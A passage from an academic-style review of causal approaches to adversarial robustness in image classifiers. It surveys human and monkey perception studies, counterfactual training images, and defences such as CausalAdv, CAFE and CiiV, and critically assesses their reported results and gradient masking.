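The fourth premise also treats human judgement as a fixed standard, but small perturbations influence people too. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023), participants could look at two altered versions of a photograph for as long as they liked. In one experiment, the first version contained a perturbation that pushed networks towards a class such as "cat", which the photograph did not show, and the second contained the mirror image of that perturbation. When asked which version looked more like a cat, people chose the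 first about 5 to 7 percentage points more often than chance.

Two similar experiments gave effects of 3 to 5 and 5 to 7 points. Each of the three experiments had nearly 400 participants and used perturbation budgets from 2 to 16 on the scale from 0 to 255, and the effect grew with the budget. Veerabadran and colleagues also briefly showed people images with larger perturbations of up to 32. People misclassified these images more often than images with the same perturbation turned upside down.

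The main experiments measured a slight preference between two nearly identical pictures, and neither answer contradicted what the photograph showed. They don't suggest that people would call an elephant a clock. Under the strict definition of a visual cause, however, even a slight change in the probability of a response changes the image's causal class. A perturbation that shifts people's answers to "Which looks more like a cat?" therefore changes the class if that answer is the response, but probably doesn't if the response is the name of the main object. A classifier built to match the first response should react to some perturbations that a classifier built to match the second should ignore.

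Other evidence on how much people and networks agree is mixed. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2019) reports that people could often guess the label a network gave an adversarial image. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020) attributes much of this agreement to educated guesses from superficial features such as colour, made when people had few labels to choose from. With better controls, agreement fell nearly to chance. Many of the images in these studies were visibly strange, so the results have limited relevance to faint perturbations.

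Single neurons are more sensitive than people's answers suggest. In *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations*, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022) recorded from 21 sites in a monkey's inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of the visual system. They fitted a network to the recordings, used it to design perturbations, showed the monkey the altered pictures, and refitted the network to the new responses, repeating the cycle over six days. To compare neurons with artificial units, they divided each change in response by how much the response normally varies between unaltered pictures.

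The neural sites were about ten times less sensitive than units in an ordinary ResNet-50, but slightly more sensitive than units in two adversarially trained networks. The sites may be more sensitive than measured, because the attackers had full access to the networks but only an approximate model of the monkey's brain. At an average L2 budget of 4, a perturbed picture from a site's least preferred category could produce as strong a response as a picture from its favourite category. At a budget of 10, the response rose to 310 spikes per second, compared with 216 for the favourite category.

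Lonnqvist, Machiraju and Herzog (2022), in *A comment on Guo et al. (2022)*, object that this doesn't show how robust the animal's perception is. If the brain represents an object through many neurons together, a perturbation that strongly affects one site may barely affect the whole. They assume that the altered pictures did not fool the monkey, which seems likely, but the monkey only had to look at the screen and never reported what it saw. Guo and colleagues' result is still evidence against seeking robustness by copying single neurons. It also suggests that a system can judge images reliably even if its parts are fragile, so finding a fragile unit in a classifier doesn't prove that the classifier's answer is fragile.

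### A theorem about loan applicants

The idea that causal features make a classifier robust has better support in strategic classification, the study of how people change their own data to get a favourable decision. In an example from Schölkopf and colleagues, a loan applicant can raise their credit score by paying off debts, which probably makes repayment more likely, or by moving to a richer neighbourhood, which probably doesn't. A lender who uses only causal features is less vulnerable to the second kind of change.

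*The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment* (Góis, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this for classifiers that accept or reject applicants. Each applicant has causal features, spurious features and a hidden property that affects both the spurious features and the outcome. Applicants will change their features at a cost of up to δ if this gets them accepted. Under certain assumptions, for every δ above some finite threshold, there is a classifier that uses only causal features and makes no errors after applicants adapt.

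Suppose that a borrower repays if income plus a hidden amount u is at least 50, where u lies between −10 and 10. Everyone with an income of 60 or more repays, nobody below 40 does, and the outcome is uncertain only in between. The lender requires an income of at least 60. If applicants can raise their incomes by up to 20, everyone in the uncertain range moves up to 60 and repays, and those who remain below 40 are correctly rejected. If applicants can raise their incomes by up to 30, more of them reach 60, and the lender still makes no errors. But if they can raise their incomes by only 10, someone who earns 45 stays at 45 because 60 is out of reach, and the lender may reject a person who would have repaid.

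The theorem assumes that the causal features and the hidden property fully determine the outcome, through a score that varies continuously. Raising a causal feature must always push the score in the same direction or leave it unchanged, whatever the hidden property is. A change of limited size must be enough to move any uncertain case to one where a good outcome is certain, and the penalty for a change must be an Lp norm. Góis and colleagues show that when these assumptions fail, a causal classifier may lose accuracy by ignoring informative features, so its advantage depends on how much the spurious features shift.

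Little of this applies to images. The lender receives income as a number, while an image classifier has to compute its causal features from pixels and can get them wrong. Larger budgets do no harm in lending because applicants who adapt also make the lender's prediction come true. If an attacker changes the causal features of a picture, people see something different, so the result is no longer an adversarial example. The attacker therefore has to keep those features the same and exploit errors in the classifier's approximation of them, but the theorem assumes that there are no such errors.

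## Counterfactual images as training data

In the manipulator loop, a person labels each image after it has been altered. Other researchers choose a factor to change, such as the background, and decide in advance how the change should affect the label. They can then produce thousands of altered training images without asking a person to label each one. These counterfactual images show how a scene would look if one factor were different. For example, a picture of a cow keeps its label if the cow is moved from a meadow to a beach, but needs a new one if the cow is removed and only the meadow remains.

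### How counterfactuals and adversarial examples are related

Researchers also use "counterfactual" for explanations of how an input would have had to differ for a model to give a different output. *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (Freiesleben, 2020) gives the example of a bank's program that rejects a loan application. A counterfactual explanation might be that the program would have approved the loan if the applicant had earned €5,000 more a year and had one fewer loan. An adversarial example would be an application that is approved because it lists two more pets than the applicant owns.

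Adversarial examples and counterfactuals can come from the same optimisation problem, which is to minimise the distance from the original input plus a weighted penalty for missing the desired answer. The searches of Szegedy and colleagues and of the manipulator are both based on this problem. Wachter and colleagues, who introduced counterfactual explanations to machine learning, called an adversarial example "a counterfactual by a different name" because of this shared basis.

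Freiesleben disagrees, and asks what the search would return for a classifier that is always right. Starting from a 3, it could still find the nearest image that the classifier calls a 9, but that image would really be a 9. Such a classifier has counterfactuals and no adversarial examples, so the two can't be the same thing. Freiesleben defines them as follows:

- A counterfactual to x is an input that gets a different answer from x, when no closer input does.
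- An adversarial example to x is an input within distance ε that gets a different answer from x, when that answer is wrong.

A counterfactual explanation needs to use the closest input that changes the model's output, because a more distant one can include irrelevant changes. For example, if the explanation compares a rejected applicant with a hypothetical successful one who also has a different gender, the rejected applicant might wrongly conclude that gender affected the decision. An attacker doesn't need the closest input and may prefer one slightly farther away because it transfers better to other models.

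Searching for the nearest image that a classifier labels differently usually returns an adversarial example. Freiesleben argues that this happens because training images of different classes lie far apart and fill very little of the space of possible images, so the nearest image with a different label tends to lie where the model had no data. Anyone who wants counterfactual images for training must therefore either produce them without searching against the classifier or restrict the search to realistic images.

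### Three ways to change a chosen factor

Chang, Adam and Goldenberg (2021), in *Towards Robust Classification Model by Counterfactual and Invariant Data Generation*, start from photographs in which people have marked the object with a box or an outline. Let r be 1 for pixels inside the marked region and 0 outside it, and let x̂ be some filler. From each photograph x they make two new images:

object removed: (1 − r) · x + r · x̂

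background replaced: r · x + (1 − r) · x̂.

The image with a new background keeps the original label y. The image without the object gets the label "not y", because the dataset has no class for an empty scene, and its loss is −ln(1 − p(y)). If the duck is removed from a picture of a pond and the network still assigns "duck" a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 2.3; at a probability of 0.1, the loss is about 0.1. The filler can be plain grey, noise, shuffled pixels, a tile of the surroundings, or a generative network's extension of the surroundings into the gap. The human marking justifies both labels, as long as no trace of the object remains. A duck-shaped hole would still reveal the class, so on ImageNet pictures the team removed a whole rectangle.

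*Counterfactual Generative Networks* (Sauer and Geiger, 2021) generates the whole image. One network produces a mask m with the object's shape, a second produces a texture f, and a third produces a background b. A fixed formula, m · f + (1 − m) · b, combines them. Each network takes its own class label, so an image can combine the shape of a glass of red wine with the texture of carbonara on a baseball field. The 1,000 ImageNet classes allow a billion such combinations. The classes given to the networks serve as the image's labels, and nobody checks whether the image matches them. For ImageNet, the classifier has three output heads on a shared network, which learn to predict the shape, texture and background classes. Its final prediction averages the outputs of the three heads. It trains on equal numbers of real and generated images.

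In *Generative Interventions for Causal Learning*, Mao, Cha and colleagues (2020) create training images with BigGAN, an existing generator that turns a class label and random noise into a picture. Moving along certain directions in BigGAN's hidden layers changes the viewpoint or the background in much the same way for every class. Mao and colleagues move random distances along 60 of these directions and keep the class label they gave the generator. They argue that a confounder links the label to such factors in ordinary photographs. For example, a ladle often appears with a hand holding it. The random moves weaken this link because they don't depend on the class. The classifier is trained to minimise its loss on real photographs plus a weighted loss on the generated ones.

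### Results on new backgrounds and settings

All results in the table below are for distribution shifts, not attacks. The figures for Chang and colleagues are for object removal and background replacement used together.

| Method | Test images | Ordinary training | With counterfactual images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chang and colleagues | ImageNet in nine broad classes, each object on a background from another class | 47.5% | 54.2% |
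| Chang and colleagues | Waterbirds, birds in the wrong setting | 76.1% | 89.6% |
| Chang and colleagues | Wildlife cameras at new locations (AUC, where 100 is perfect) | 70.2 | 72.3 |
| Sauer and Geiger | MNIST digits in random colours | 35.9% | 95.1% |
| Sauer and Geiger | MNIST digits with random natural textures | 10.1% | 85.7% |
| Sauer and Geiger | ImageNet in nine broad classes, random backgrounds | 78.9% | 80.1% |
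| Mao and colleagues | ObjectNet, household objects from odd angles (ResNet-152) | 37.4% | 39.4% |

The gains are largest where the experimenters built a misleading cue into the training set. In the altered MNIST collections, the colour or texture matched the digit in at least 90% of training images but was random in the test images. On photographs without a planted cue, the gains were about two points. Even that gain is doubtful for the wildlife cameras, since repeated runs differed by one or two points. Another method, which adds no images but penalises the network for sensitivity to pixels outside the object, did as well, at 72.2.

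Sauer and Geiger also report that training on their images lowered a measure of reliance on backgrounds. The gap in accuracy between objects on backgrounds from their own class and objects on random backgrounds fell from 7.3 points to 3.3. Most of that change came from a 2.8-point drop in accuracy on same-class backgrounds, which help the classifier, while accuracy on random backgrounds rose by only 1.2 points.

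The choice of filler strongly affects the result. On Waterbirds, removing the bird and letting a generative network continue the scenery raised accuracy in the wrong setting from 76.1% to 85.6%, but lowered it by three points in the usual setting. Filling the gap with noise lowered accuracy in the wrong setting to 73.2%, and shuffled pixels lowered it to 71.7%. Chang and colleagues conclude that removal works best when the result looks natural. A network can probably learn to spot an unnatural patch without learning anything about birds.

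Mao and colleagues compared their images with plain samples from the same generator. Adding plain samples left the larger network at 36.4% on ObjectNet, slightly worse than adding no generated images, so the changes of viewpoint and background seem to help. The causal explanation is less secure. Training with the altered images also cut a smaller network's error on noisy, blurred and otherwise corrupted pictures from 87.2 to 74.7, on a scale where the older network AlexNet scores 100. The largest reductions were for noise and pixelation, which have nothing to do with viewpoint or background.

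Their theorem doesn't settle the matter either. It states that under an intervention z, the causal effect of image x on label y lies between

P(y, x | z) and P(y, x | z) + 1 − P(x | z).

The interval is 1 − P(x | z) wide, so interventions that make real photographs more probable narrow it. The best one found reaches an estimated log-probability of −5.162, which is a probability of about 0.006 if the logarithm is natural. The interval would then still be more than 0.99 wide on a scale from 0 to 1. Accuracy rose as the interval narrowed, but this may be because a generator that gives real photographs a higher probability also makes better training images.

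Two teams at the University of Amsterdam tried to repeat Sauer and Geiger's work, with mixed results. In *[Re] Counterfactual Generative Networks*, Ankit, Ambekar and colleagues (2022) matched the published accuracy when they used the original generators, with 97.0% on coloured digits and 88.4% on textured ones. When they trained new generators with the settings supplied, accuracy fell to 69.0% and 72.9%. On a small version of ImageNet with about 35,000 training photographs, adding counterfactual images reduced accuracy on ordinary test pictures from 73.1% to 11.4%.

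Bagad, Hilders and colleagues (2022), in *[Re] Reproducibility Study of "Counterfactual Generative Networks"*, used the same small collection and got 56.2%, so the first team's set-up probably contributed to the collapse. They judge that the main claims largely hold. But their classifier for textured digits fell from 81.4% to 62.8% when they added the original training images to the counterfactual ones, possibly because the originals bring the misleading textures back. Ankit and colleagues found a small difference in the opposite direction, and Bagad and colleagues ran most of their experiments only once.

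### Why these gains don't carry over to attacks

Changing an image's background leaves the object's pixels unchanged, including any non-robust features in them, so training on the new image does not penalize the network for using those features. BigGAN was trained on ImageNet, so the objects that Mao and colleagues generate with it may well contain the same features.

Sauer and Geiger's images come closer to addressing the problem. Their shape head is trained on images with textures from random classes, so fine patterns in the texture no longer indicate the correct shape. However, the other two heads learn to rely on textures and backgrounds, and their outputs contribute to the final prediction. An attacker could also exploit errors in the shape head that are unrelated to texture. All three methods vary factors that people can name, while an attacker can change an image in any direction in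 image space.

Chang and colleagues used the fast gradient sign method only to make training images. They attacked the background, left the object alone and kept the label, which amounts to adversarial training confined to the background. On the wildlife cameras, this raised the score at new locations from 70.2 to 71.9. On Waterbirds, it lowered accuracy in the wrong setting from 76.1% to 69.3%. Like Moayeri and colleagues' results, these suggest that training on small perturbations is an unreliable way to stop a network depending on backgrounds. Training on counterfactual images is probably also an unreliable defence against small perturbations, but only a test under attack can show whether it helps.

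### Training the classifier and the generator together

*Counterfactual Image Generation for adversarially robust and interpretable Classifiers* (Bischof, Scheidegger and colleagues, 2023) tests this on over 5,800 photographs of apples, some healthy and some damaged by worms. A generator alters each photograph to look like the other class by adding or removing a wormhole. A classifier labels pictures as real and undamaged, real and damaged, or fake. The generator is trained to make the classifier label its pictures as real and of the opposite class, with a penalty on the total change to keep the alterations small. Both networks train at the same time, so the generator keeps learning changes that fool the current classifier.

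With this arrangement, nobody has to decide whether a healthy apple with a painted wormhole counts as damaged. The classifier only has to label the picture fake, which is true by construction. On ordinary photographs, the best classifier was 97.9% accurate, compared with 98.0% for the same network trained normally. The accuracy of a smaller network, a ResNet-18, fell from 93.2% to 83.6%.

Bischof and colleagues then attacked the best classifier with ten steps of targeted projected gradient descent. The classifier kept a higher F1 score, which combines missed defects and false alarms, than its normally trained counterpart. The generator, which can also classify apples, was no more robust than an ordinary network of the same design. The paper varies the step size and states no single perturbation budget, so these results can't be compared with robust accuracy at 8/255. A ten-step attack is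 also too weak to rule out gradient masking. The comparison included no adversarially trained network, so it leaves open whether adversarial training would have done better with the same resources. The experiment therefore shows some resistance to one attack on a two-class task.

### Plausible counterfactuals with wrong labels

Sadiku, Chitranshi and colleagues (2025), in *Training on Plausible Counterfactuals Removes Spurious Correlations*, do search against a classifier, but they add a term that favours realistic results. For an image x and a target class t, they look for the x′ that minimises

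‖x′ − x‖₂² + γ · L(x′, t) − τ · q(x′, t) + β · ‖x′ − x‖₀.

The first term keeps the change small, and the second pushes the classifier's prediction towards t. In the third, q estimates how typical x′ is of class t. The last counts how many pixel values have changed. The constants γ, τ and β set the terms' relative weights. They then trained a new classifier on the altered images, each labelled with its target class, and tested it on normal images with the correct labels. Ilyas and colleagues had done the same with adversarial perturbations.

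The new classifier got 86.5% of normal Waterbirds test images right, compared with 87.6% after ordinary training, but it relied less on the background. In the group of images where each classifier did worst, accuracy was 76.1% for the new classifier, 65.0% after ordinary training, and 56.6% or 61.7%, depending on the norm, after training on perturbations from projected gradient descent. On a second dataset, which shows mostly big dogs outdoors and small dogs indoors, the new classifier's overall accuracy was 81.8%, compared with 83.1% after ordinary training. Sadiku and colleagues claim an advantage over ordinary training in the worst group only for Waterbirds.

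Sadiku and colleagues chose the target classes at random, so the background of a training image no longer predicted its label. The same was true of the ordinary adversarial perturbations, so this can't explain why the plausible ones did better. Sadiku and colleagues think the plausible changes contain more of the features that really distinguish the classes. Fewer of the labels may also have been wrong than the paper suggests. Its formal definition requires a target that differs from the true class, but with two classes, a random target is the true class half the time.

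These accuracies were all measured under distribution shift, and there is little reason to expect such a classifier to resist attacks. The changes in the counterfactual images are so faint that the paper magnifies them 40 times to make them visible. Adversarial training rewards a network for keeping its answer when someone adds a faint perturbation. Training on these images instead rewards it for changing its answer to the one the perturbation indicates. A network trained this way could learn to ignore the water behind a bird and still be easy to fool.

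### Counterfactuals from diffusion models

Diffusion models can make an attack produce visible changes to an image. *Diffusion Counterfactuals for Image Regressors* (2025) describes a method called ACE, which adds a step to an ordinary gradient attack. Before the altered image reaches the classifier, a diffusion model adds some noise to it and then removes the noise. This filters out faint, unnatural patterns, so the attack can change the classifier's prediction only by altering features that remain after this filtering, such as a facial expression.

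Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, build on a successor of ACE, and their procedure is the closest modern relative of the manipulator loop:

1. For each training image, choose a different target class and generate a counterfactual that the current classifier assigns to it.
2. Show the original and the counterfactual to a teacher, who decides whether the feature that defines the class has really changed.
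3. If it has not, add the counterfactual to the training set with the original label.
4. Retrain the classifier and repeat.

Suppose a classifier has to recognise blond hair and nearly all the blond people in its training set are women. A search for a counterfactual that the classifier labels "not blond" may turn a picture of a blond woman into one of a blond man. The teacher recognises that the hair is still blond, and the picture is added to the training set, where blond men are rare. Nobody has to know beforehand that gender is the misleading feature. The teacher can be a person, but Bender and colleagues consider this impractical for thousands of images. Their alternatives are a network trained on data without the misleading correlation, or a program that checks whether the right region of the picture has changed. They decide when to stop based on the share of counterfactuals that the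 teacher accepts, which is one minus the manipulation error of Chalupka and colleagues.

They tested the method on five collections, including tissue samples from different hospitals and images of rat ovaries from an industrial toxicity test. They report that it outperformed methods that give more weight to rare groups of images, particularly when data were scarce and the misleading correlation was strong. These results, too, concern distribution shift. The diffusion filter spares the teacher from reviewing pictures that differ only by invisible noise. But those pictures are the adversarial examples, which made up most of the manipulator loop's early exemplars, and with the filter in place a classifier is hardly ever trained on them.

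Medical researchers have also begun to use such images. *Healthy Counterfactual Generation via Diffusion Inpainting for Mammography Classification* (2026) describes adding artificially healthy mammograms to the training data of four classifiers. All four missed fewer cancers, and recall rose by up to 4.6%, although some gave slightly more false alarms. The evaluation used the original test set, so it did not measure robustness to distribution shift or adversarial attacks.

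The clearest benefit of diffusion models against attacks comes from ordinary synthetic images rather than counterfactual ones. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) reports that adversarial training makes classifiers more robust to AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet when it uses such images and also aligns the classifier's internal features with those of a diffusion model. The synthetic images add variety without changing any chosen factor, and the robustness to perturbations still comes from adversarial training.

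Counterfactual images may conflict with adversarial training when they lie close to the originals. In *Do Counterfactual Examples Complicate Adversarial Training?*, Yeats, Darwin and colleagues (2024) took 10,000 training images from CIFAR-10 and 10,000 from SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers. They used a diffusion model to produce two versions of each image in each of the ten classes, with an extra term that pulled each version towards the original. Ordinary classifiers mostly assigned these versions to the intended class. Networks adversarially trained with an L2 budget did very poorly on the versions with a new class, and often gave them the original image's label. These networks were also less confident about training images that had a counterfactual nearby. On CIFAR-10, the distance to the counterfactuals accounted for 39% of the variation in confidence.

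On SVHN, training failed completely at budgets of 0.5 or more. Many of the counterfactuals were a distance of about 1 from their originals, so a budget of 0.5 reaches halfway to another class, where an image could belong to either. Yeats and colleagues conclude that robust networks learn to ignore some features that are meaningful to people. Tramèr and colleagues had found the same for handwritten digits, using human judges. Yeats and colleagues relied mainly on an ordinary classifier, which small perturbations can fool, to judge their images, and they acknowledge that the diffusion method failed in some cases on SVHN. People would need to label these images to establish how many the robust networks got wrong.

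## Adversarial defences built on causal models

Another group of defences keeps the usual training images rather than using counterfactual ones, and starts from a causal graph, a diagram in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the first influences the second. Researchers use the graph to justify an extra term in the training loss, a change to the input, or a new way of predicting the label. Most of these defences also use adversarial training, so the main question is how much the causal part adds to it.

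### CausalAdv, from graph to loss

Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2021), in *CausalAdv*, begin with the process that produces an attacked image. The content C, such as a cat's shape, and the style S, which is everything else that affects the pixels, together produce the natural image X. Content alone determines the label Y. An attacker computes the perturbation E from the image, its label and the network's parameters θ, and adds it to X to get the attacked image X̃:

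C → Y,  C → X ← S,  (X, Y, θ) → E,  X → X̃ ← E.

Content and style are independent in this graph, but they become correlated once the image is known. Suppose a dark patch in a photograph could come from an animal's fur or from a shadow. If we see the patch and then learn there was no shadow, dark fur becomes more likely. So style can help predict the label of a given image even though it doesn't affect the label. Zhang and colleagues attribute adversarial examples to networks' reliance on this correlation.

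They then split the probability of a label by style, for natural and for attacked images:

P(Y | X) = Σ P(s | X) · P(Y | X, s),

P_θ(Y | X̃) = Σ P_θ(s | X̃) · P_θ(Y | X̃, s), each summed over all styles s.

A small perturbation hardly changes the style, so they conclude that an attack must work through the last factor, the relation between label and style in a given image. Training should therefore make this relation the same for natural and attacked images, along with the overall relation between image and label:

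minimise d(P(Y | X), P_θ(Y | X̃)) + λ · average over s of d(P(Y | X, s), P_θ(Y | X̃, s)).

Here d measures how far apart two distributions are, and λ sets the weight of the second term. Nobody can compute these distances directly. Zhang and colleagues replace each with an approximate bound that compares predictions with labels, once on attacked images and once on natural ones. The result is a sum of ordinary classification losses:

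L(h(X + E), Y) + γ · L(h(X), Y) + λ · [ L(g(X + E), Y) + β · L(g(X), Y) ].

People will use the classifier h. The second classifier, g, predicts the label from style alone. Zhang and colleagues look for style in the network's last hidden layer, where they treat the directions that h uses to compute its class scores as content and the directions at right angles to them as style. If the layer has 512 numbers and there are ten classes, content takes up at most ten dimensions and style at least 502.

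They model the style of an image as a normal distribution around its position μ in those remaining directions. Averaging g's loss over all possible styles would take too long, so they minimise an upper bound on the average, for which g gives class i the probability

exp(wᵢ · μ) / Σ exp(wⱼ · μ + (σ²/2) · ‖wⱼ − wᵢ‖²), summed over all classes j.

Here wᵢ is the list of g's weights for class i, and σ² is the variance of the style. This is the usual formula for turning scores into probabilities, except that it adds to the score of every rival class, so g has to give the correct class a higher score than the others by some margin.

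For CIFAR-10, one version of the method sets γ to 0 and both λ and β to 1. Suppose h gives the correct class a probability of 0.5 on an attacked image, while g gives it 0.4 on the attacked image and 0.8 on the natural one. The loss is then 0.69 + 0.92 + 0.22 = 1.83. With λ at 0, only the first term, 0.69, would remain, which is the loss that Mądry and colleagues use. Zhang and colleagues note this, and also that a second version, which replaces the label in the first term with the network's own prediction, becomes TRADES when λ is 0. In both versions, the causal derivation therefore yields adversarial training plus one new term.

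The new term rewards the network for predicting the label from style, on attacked images as well as natural ones. If networks are vulnerable because they rely on the correlation between style and label, one might expect training to remove that correlation instead. In effect, the term adds a second adversarially trained classifier that uses the directions the first one does not use. This could well improve robustness for reasons unrelated to causality.

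### What the extra term in CausalAdv adds

When λ is 0, the method reduces to plain adversarial training or TRADES, so comparing it with them shows what the causal term adds. With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and a perturbation budget of 8/255, the term raised accuracy under 20 steps of projected gradient descent from 51.92% to 54.44% for plain adversarial training, and from 53.64% to 54.55% for TRADES. Clean accuracy fell from 83.56% to 80.42% for plain adversarial training and hardly changed for TRADES. On CIFAR-100, the term raised robust accuracy by 2.5 and 0.7 points, respectively. With a larger network on CIFAR-10, it raised accuracy under AutoAttack by 2.0 points for plain adversarial training and 1.6 for TRADES.

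These figures for the ResNet-18 come from the point in training when each network was most robust. By the end of training, plain adversarial training had dropped to 46.38%, and the version with the causal term had dropped only to 51.82%. Such drops occur because networks can overfit to the attacked training images. The causal term added 2.5 points at the best point and 5.4 at the end, so it seems to work partly by limiting overfitting. A second classifier on randomly chosen directions might do the same. Zhang and colleagues did not try one, so their comparison shows that the term helps but not that the split into content and style matters.

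The paper's adaptive attack, which added the new training loss to the attacker's objective, lowered accuracy only from 51.82% to 51.68%. But running the ordinary attack for 100 steps instead of 20 lowered it to 48.05%, so the adaptive attack was far from the strongest available. The AutoAttack results are better evidence because the finished classifier is an ordinary network with no randomness or preprocessing, and AutoAttack suits such networks well.

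Zhang and colleagues describe their work as the first attempt to use causality to understand and reduce adversarial vulnerability. Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt had proposed the manipulator loop seven years earlier.

### Instrumental variables

Two other defences use instrumental variables, a method from economics for measuring an effect when the confounders are unknown. An instrumental variable must influence the supposed cause, be independent of the confounders, and affect the outcome only through that cause. *Demystifying Causal Features on Adversarial Examples and Causal Inoculation for Robust Network* (Kim, Lee and Ro, 2023) gives a well-known example by the economist David Card, who wanted to know how much education raises earnings. Ability and family background may affect both. Card used the distance to the nearest college as an instrument, since living near one makes people more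 likely to study but shouldn't otherwise affect their pay.

Suppose each year of education adds 2 units to a person's earnings, and each unit of ability adds 3 units to earnings and leads to one more year of education. Among people who live equally far from a college, those with an extra year of education earn 5 units more, which overstates the effect of education. Now suppose that living near a college leads to one more year of education on average, and that people near and far have the same average ability. Those who live near then earn 2 units more on average. Dividing this difference in earnings by the difference in education gives the true effect of education, 2, although nobody has measured ability.

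The method works only if the instrument is valid. If colleges tended to be in towns with better-paid jobs, distance would affect earnings by another route and the estimate would be wrong.

### CAFE and its instrument

In Kim and colleagues' graph, the treatment T is the list of features that a network computes from an attacked image, and the outcome Y is a set of "causal features" that lead to the correct prediction. Unknown confounders affect both. The instrument Z is the difference between the features of the attacked image and those of the natural one:

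Z → T → Y, with confounders influencing T and Y.

To estimate the causal features, they train two small networks against each other on top of an adversarially trained classifier. One turns the feature difference into features that give the right label, and the other distorts the difference to make this as hard as possible. The first network can't be used on new images, because it needs both the attacked image and its natural original. Kim and colleagues therefore search for a small perturbation of the original image that makes the classifier's prediction match the one from the causal features. They then train a new classifier with an extra term:

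the usual defence loss + KL( p(image perturbed towards the causal features) ‖ p(attacked image) ).

The first of the two small networks learned from the correct labels, so the perturbed image is roughly the original changed slightly towards the correct class. TRADES also moves the prediction on the attacked image towards another prediction, but it uses the prediction on the unaltered image. The causal reasoning therefore mainly changes the target of a familiar kind of loss.

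The instrument looks doubtful because an attacker computes the perturbation from the image, the label and the network, so the resulting feature difference is unlikely to be independent of whatever else connects the features with the label. Kim and colleagues argue that the difference has no direct link with the outcome, because the network classifies 0.0% of images correctly when it receives only the difference. But guessing would give 10% on a dataset with ten classes, so a score of zero on two such datasets suggests that the difference reliably points away from the correct class and so carries a good deal of information about the label.

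The method, called CAFE, still improves measured robustness. Kim and colleagues added it to five kinds of adversarial training on three network designs. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255, accuracy under AutoAttack rose by 0.6 to 3.9 points, and only plain adversarial training gained 2 points or more. On Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, the gains were 0.6 to 2.2 points at 4/255. Accuracy improved in every combination they tried, so chance is an unlikely explanation, but this provides little evidence about whether the estimated features are causes.

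### CiiV and sampling the image

Tang, Tao and Zhang (2021), in *Adversarial Visual Robustness by Causal Intervention*, use an instrument that the experimenter controls. In their graph, an unknown pattern C affects both the image X and the prediction Y, and the image also affects the prediction directly. The instrument R is a mask that keeps some pixels and blacks out the rest:

R → X → Y, with C → X and C → Y.

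CiiV masks images in a way modelled on the human eye, which sees most sharply at the centre of its gaze. Each mask keeps more pixels near a chosen centre and fewer further away, and the pixels are picked partly at random. The method uses nine centres, arranged in a three-by-three grid over the image. Before applying the mask, it adds random amounts between −0.9 and 0.9 to the brightness values, sets negative results to zero, and averages three such versions. The sampling is a layer of the network, so it affects prediction as well as training.

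Tang and colleagues assume that the response to a real object grows in proportion to the share of the image that a mask reveals, while the response to a misleading pattern doesn't. If masks rᵢ and rⱼ reveal shares αᵢ and αⱼ, they add this penalty to the training loss:

‖ αⱼ · response under rᵢ − αᵢ · response under rⱼ ‖, summed over pairs of masks.

Suppose one mask reveals 60% of the image and another 30%. Responses of 6 and 3 would incur no penalty, since 0.3 · 6 − 0.6 · 3 = 0. If the response were 6 under both masks, the penalty would be 1.8.

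A random mask is a much better candidate for an instrument than CAFE's feature difference, because nothing in the photograph influences it. But an instrument can only separate the effect of the whole image from the effect of something outside it, and nothing outside the image affects a classifier's answer. Separating good features from bad ones within the image is harder, and the mask hides parts of both. That separation therefore depends entirely on the assumption of proportional responses, which is questionable because people may recognise an elephant as surely from half a picture as from the whole.

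Tang and colleagues limit their claim to fragile, local patterns. They acknowledge that their method wouldn't stop a classifier from using a keyboard as evidence of a monitor, since the two often appear together. They consider this harmless here because a small perturbation can't add or remove a keyboard.

The demonstration of CiiV used images of triangles, squares and circles with small coloured blocks scattered around them. Each block had an 80% chance of having the colour associated with the shape in the image. Attacks on an ordinary network mostly recoloured the blocks, while attacks on a network using CiiV altered the shapes. The perturbation budget was 128/255, sixteen times the usual value for CIFAR-10, so the demonstration shows whether each network used block colour or shape, but not how either would respond to a faint perturbation.

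### Does the randomness protect CiiV?

On CIFAR-10, Tang and colleagues measured 43.23% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 for a ResNet-18 with CiiV and no adversarial training, almost the same as the 43.18% for plain adversarial training. CiiV's clean accuracy was higher (86.89% compared with 83.94%). Combining the two methods gave 54.21% accuracy under attack. On mini-ImageNet, a small version of ImageNet, CiiV alone did worse than adversarial training (8.73% compared with 13.52%), and the combination reached 19.30%.

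In their CIFAR-100 tests, an ordinary network's accuracy fell to 0% under AutoAttack. Accuracy was 18.32% with the random sampling alone and 23.05% when the causal penalty was added. About four fifths of the apparent robustness therefore came from the sampling.

Random sampling can mask gradients. Tang and colleagues varied the number of noisy versions that the network averages, and averaging more of them should reduce the randomness. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under AutoAttack was 57.25% with one version, 43.23% with three and 37.87% with five, while clean accuracy rose from 82.44% to 88.29%. They interpret this as a sign that more noise suppresses more misleading patterns. Noise can make a classifier more stable, as randomised smoothing shows, but the same numbers would result if less averaging just made the attack fail more often.

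Another result also suggests gradient masking. With an L2 budget of 0.5, AutoAttack lowered the accuracy of the CiiV network, a ResNet-18 with random masks, by only 4.4 points, from 86.89% to 82.48%. The vision transformer with the best result at that budget lost 10.9 points, although it is much larger and was adversarially trained on a huge number of images. The CiiV network is unlikely to be as stable as its small loss of accuracy suggests.

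Tang and colleagues ran several checks for masked gradients. Many small attack steps worked better than one large step, accuracy fell to zero as the budget grew, and attacks without gradients did much worse than those with them. But a defence can pass such checks and still lose accuracy to a better attack, as the earlier example of a network with 44.83% accuracy showed. Tang and colleagues also describe CiiV as robust to adaptive attacks, including AutoAttack, but AutoAttack is a fixed set of attacks. An adaptive attack on CiiV would average the gradient over many random masks and noise values at every step. None of the tests they describe does this, so CiiV's robustness when used alone remains in doubt.

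### ADML and the effect of a perturbation

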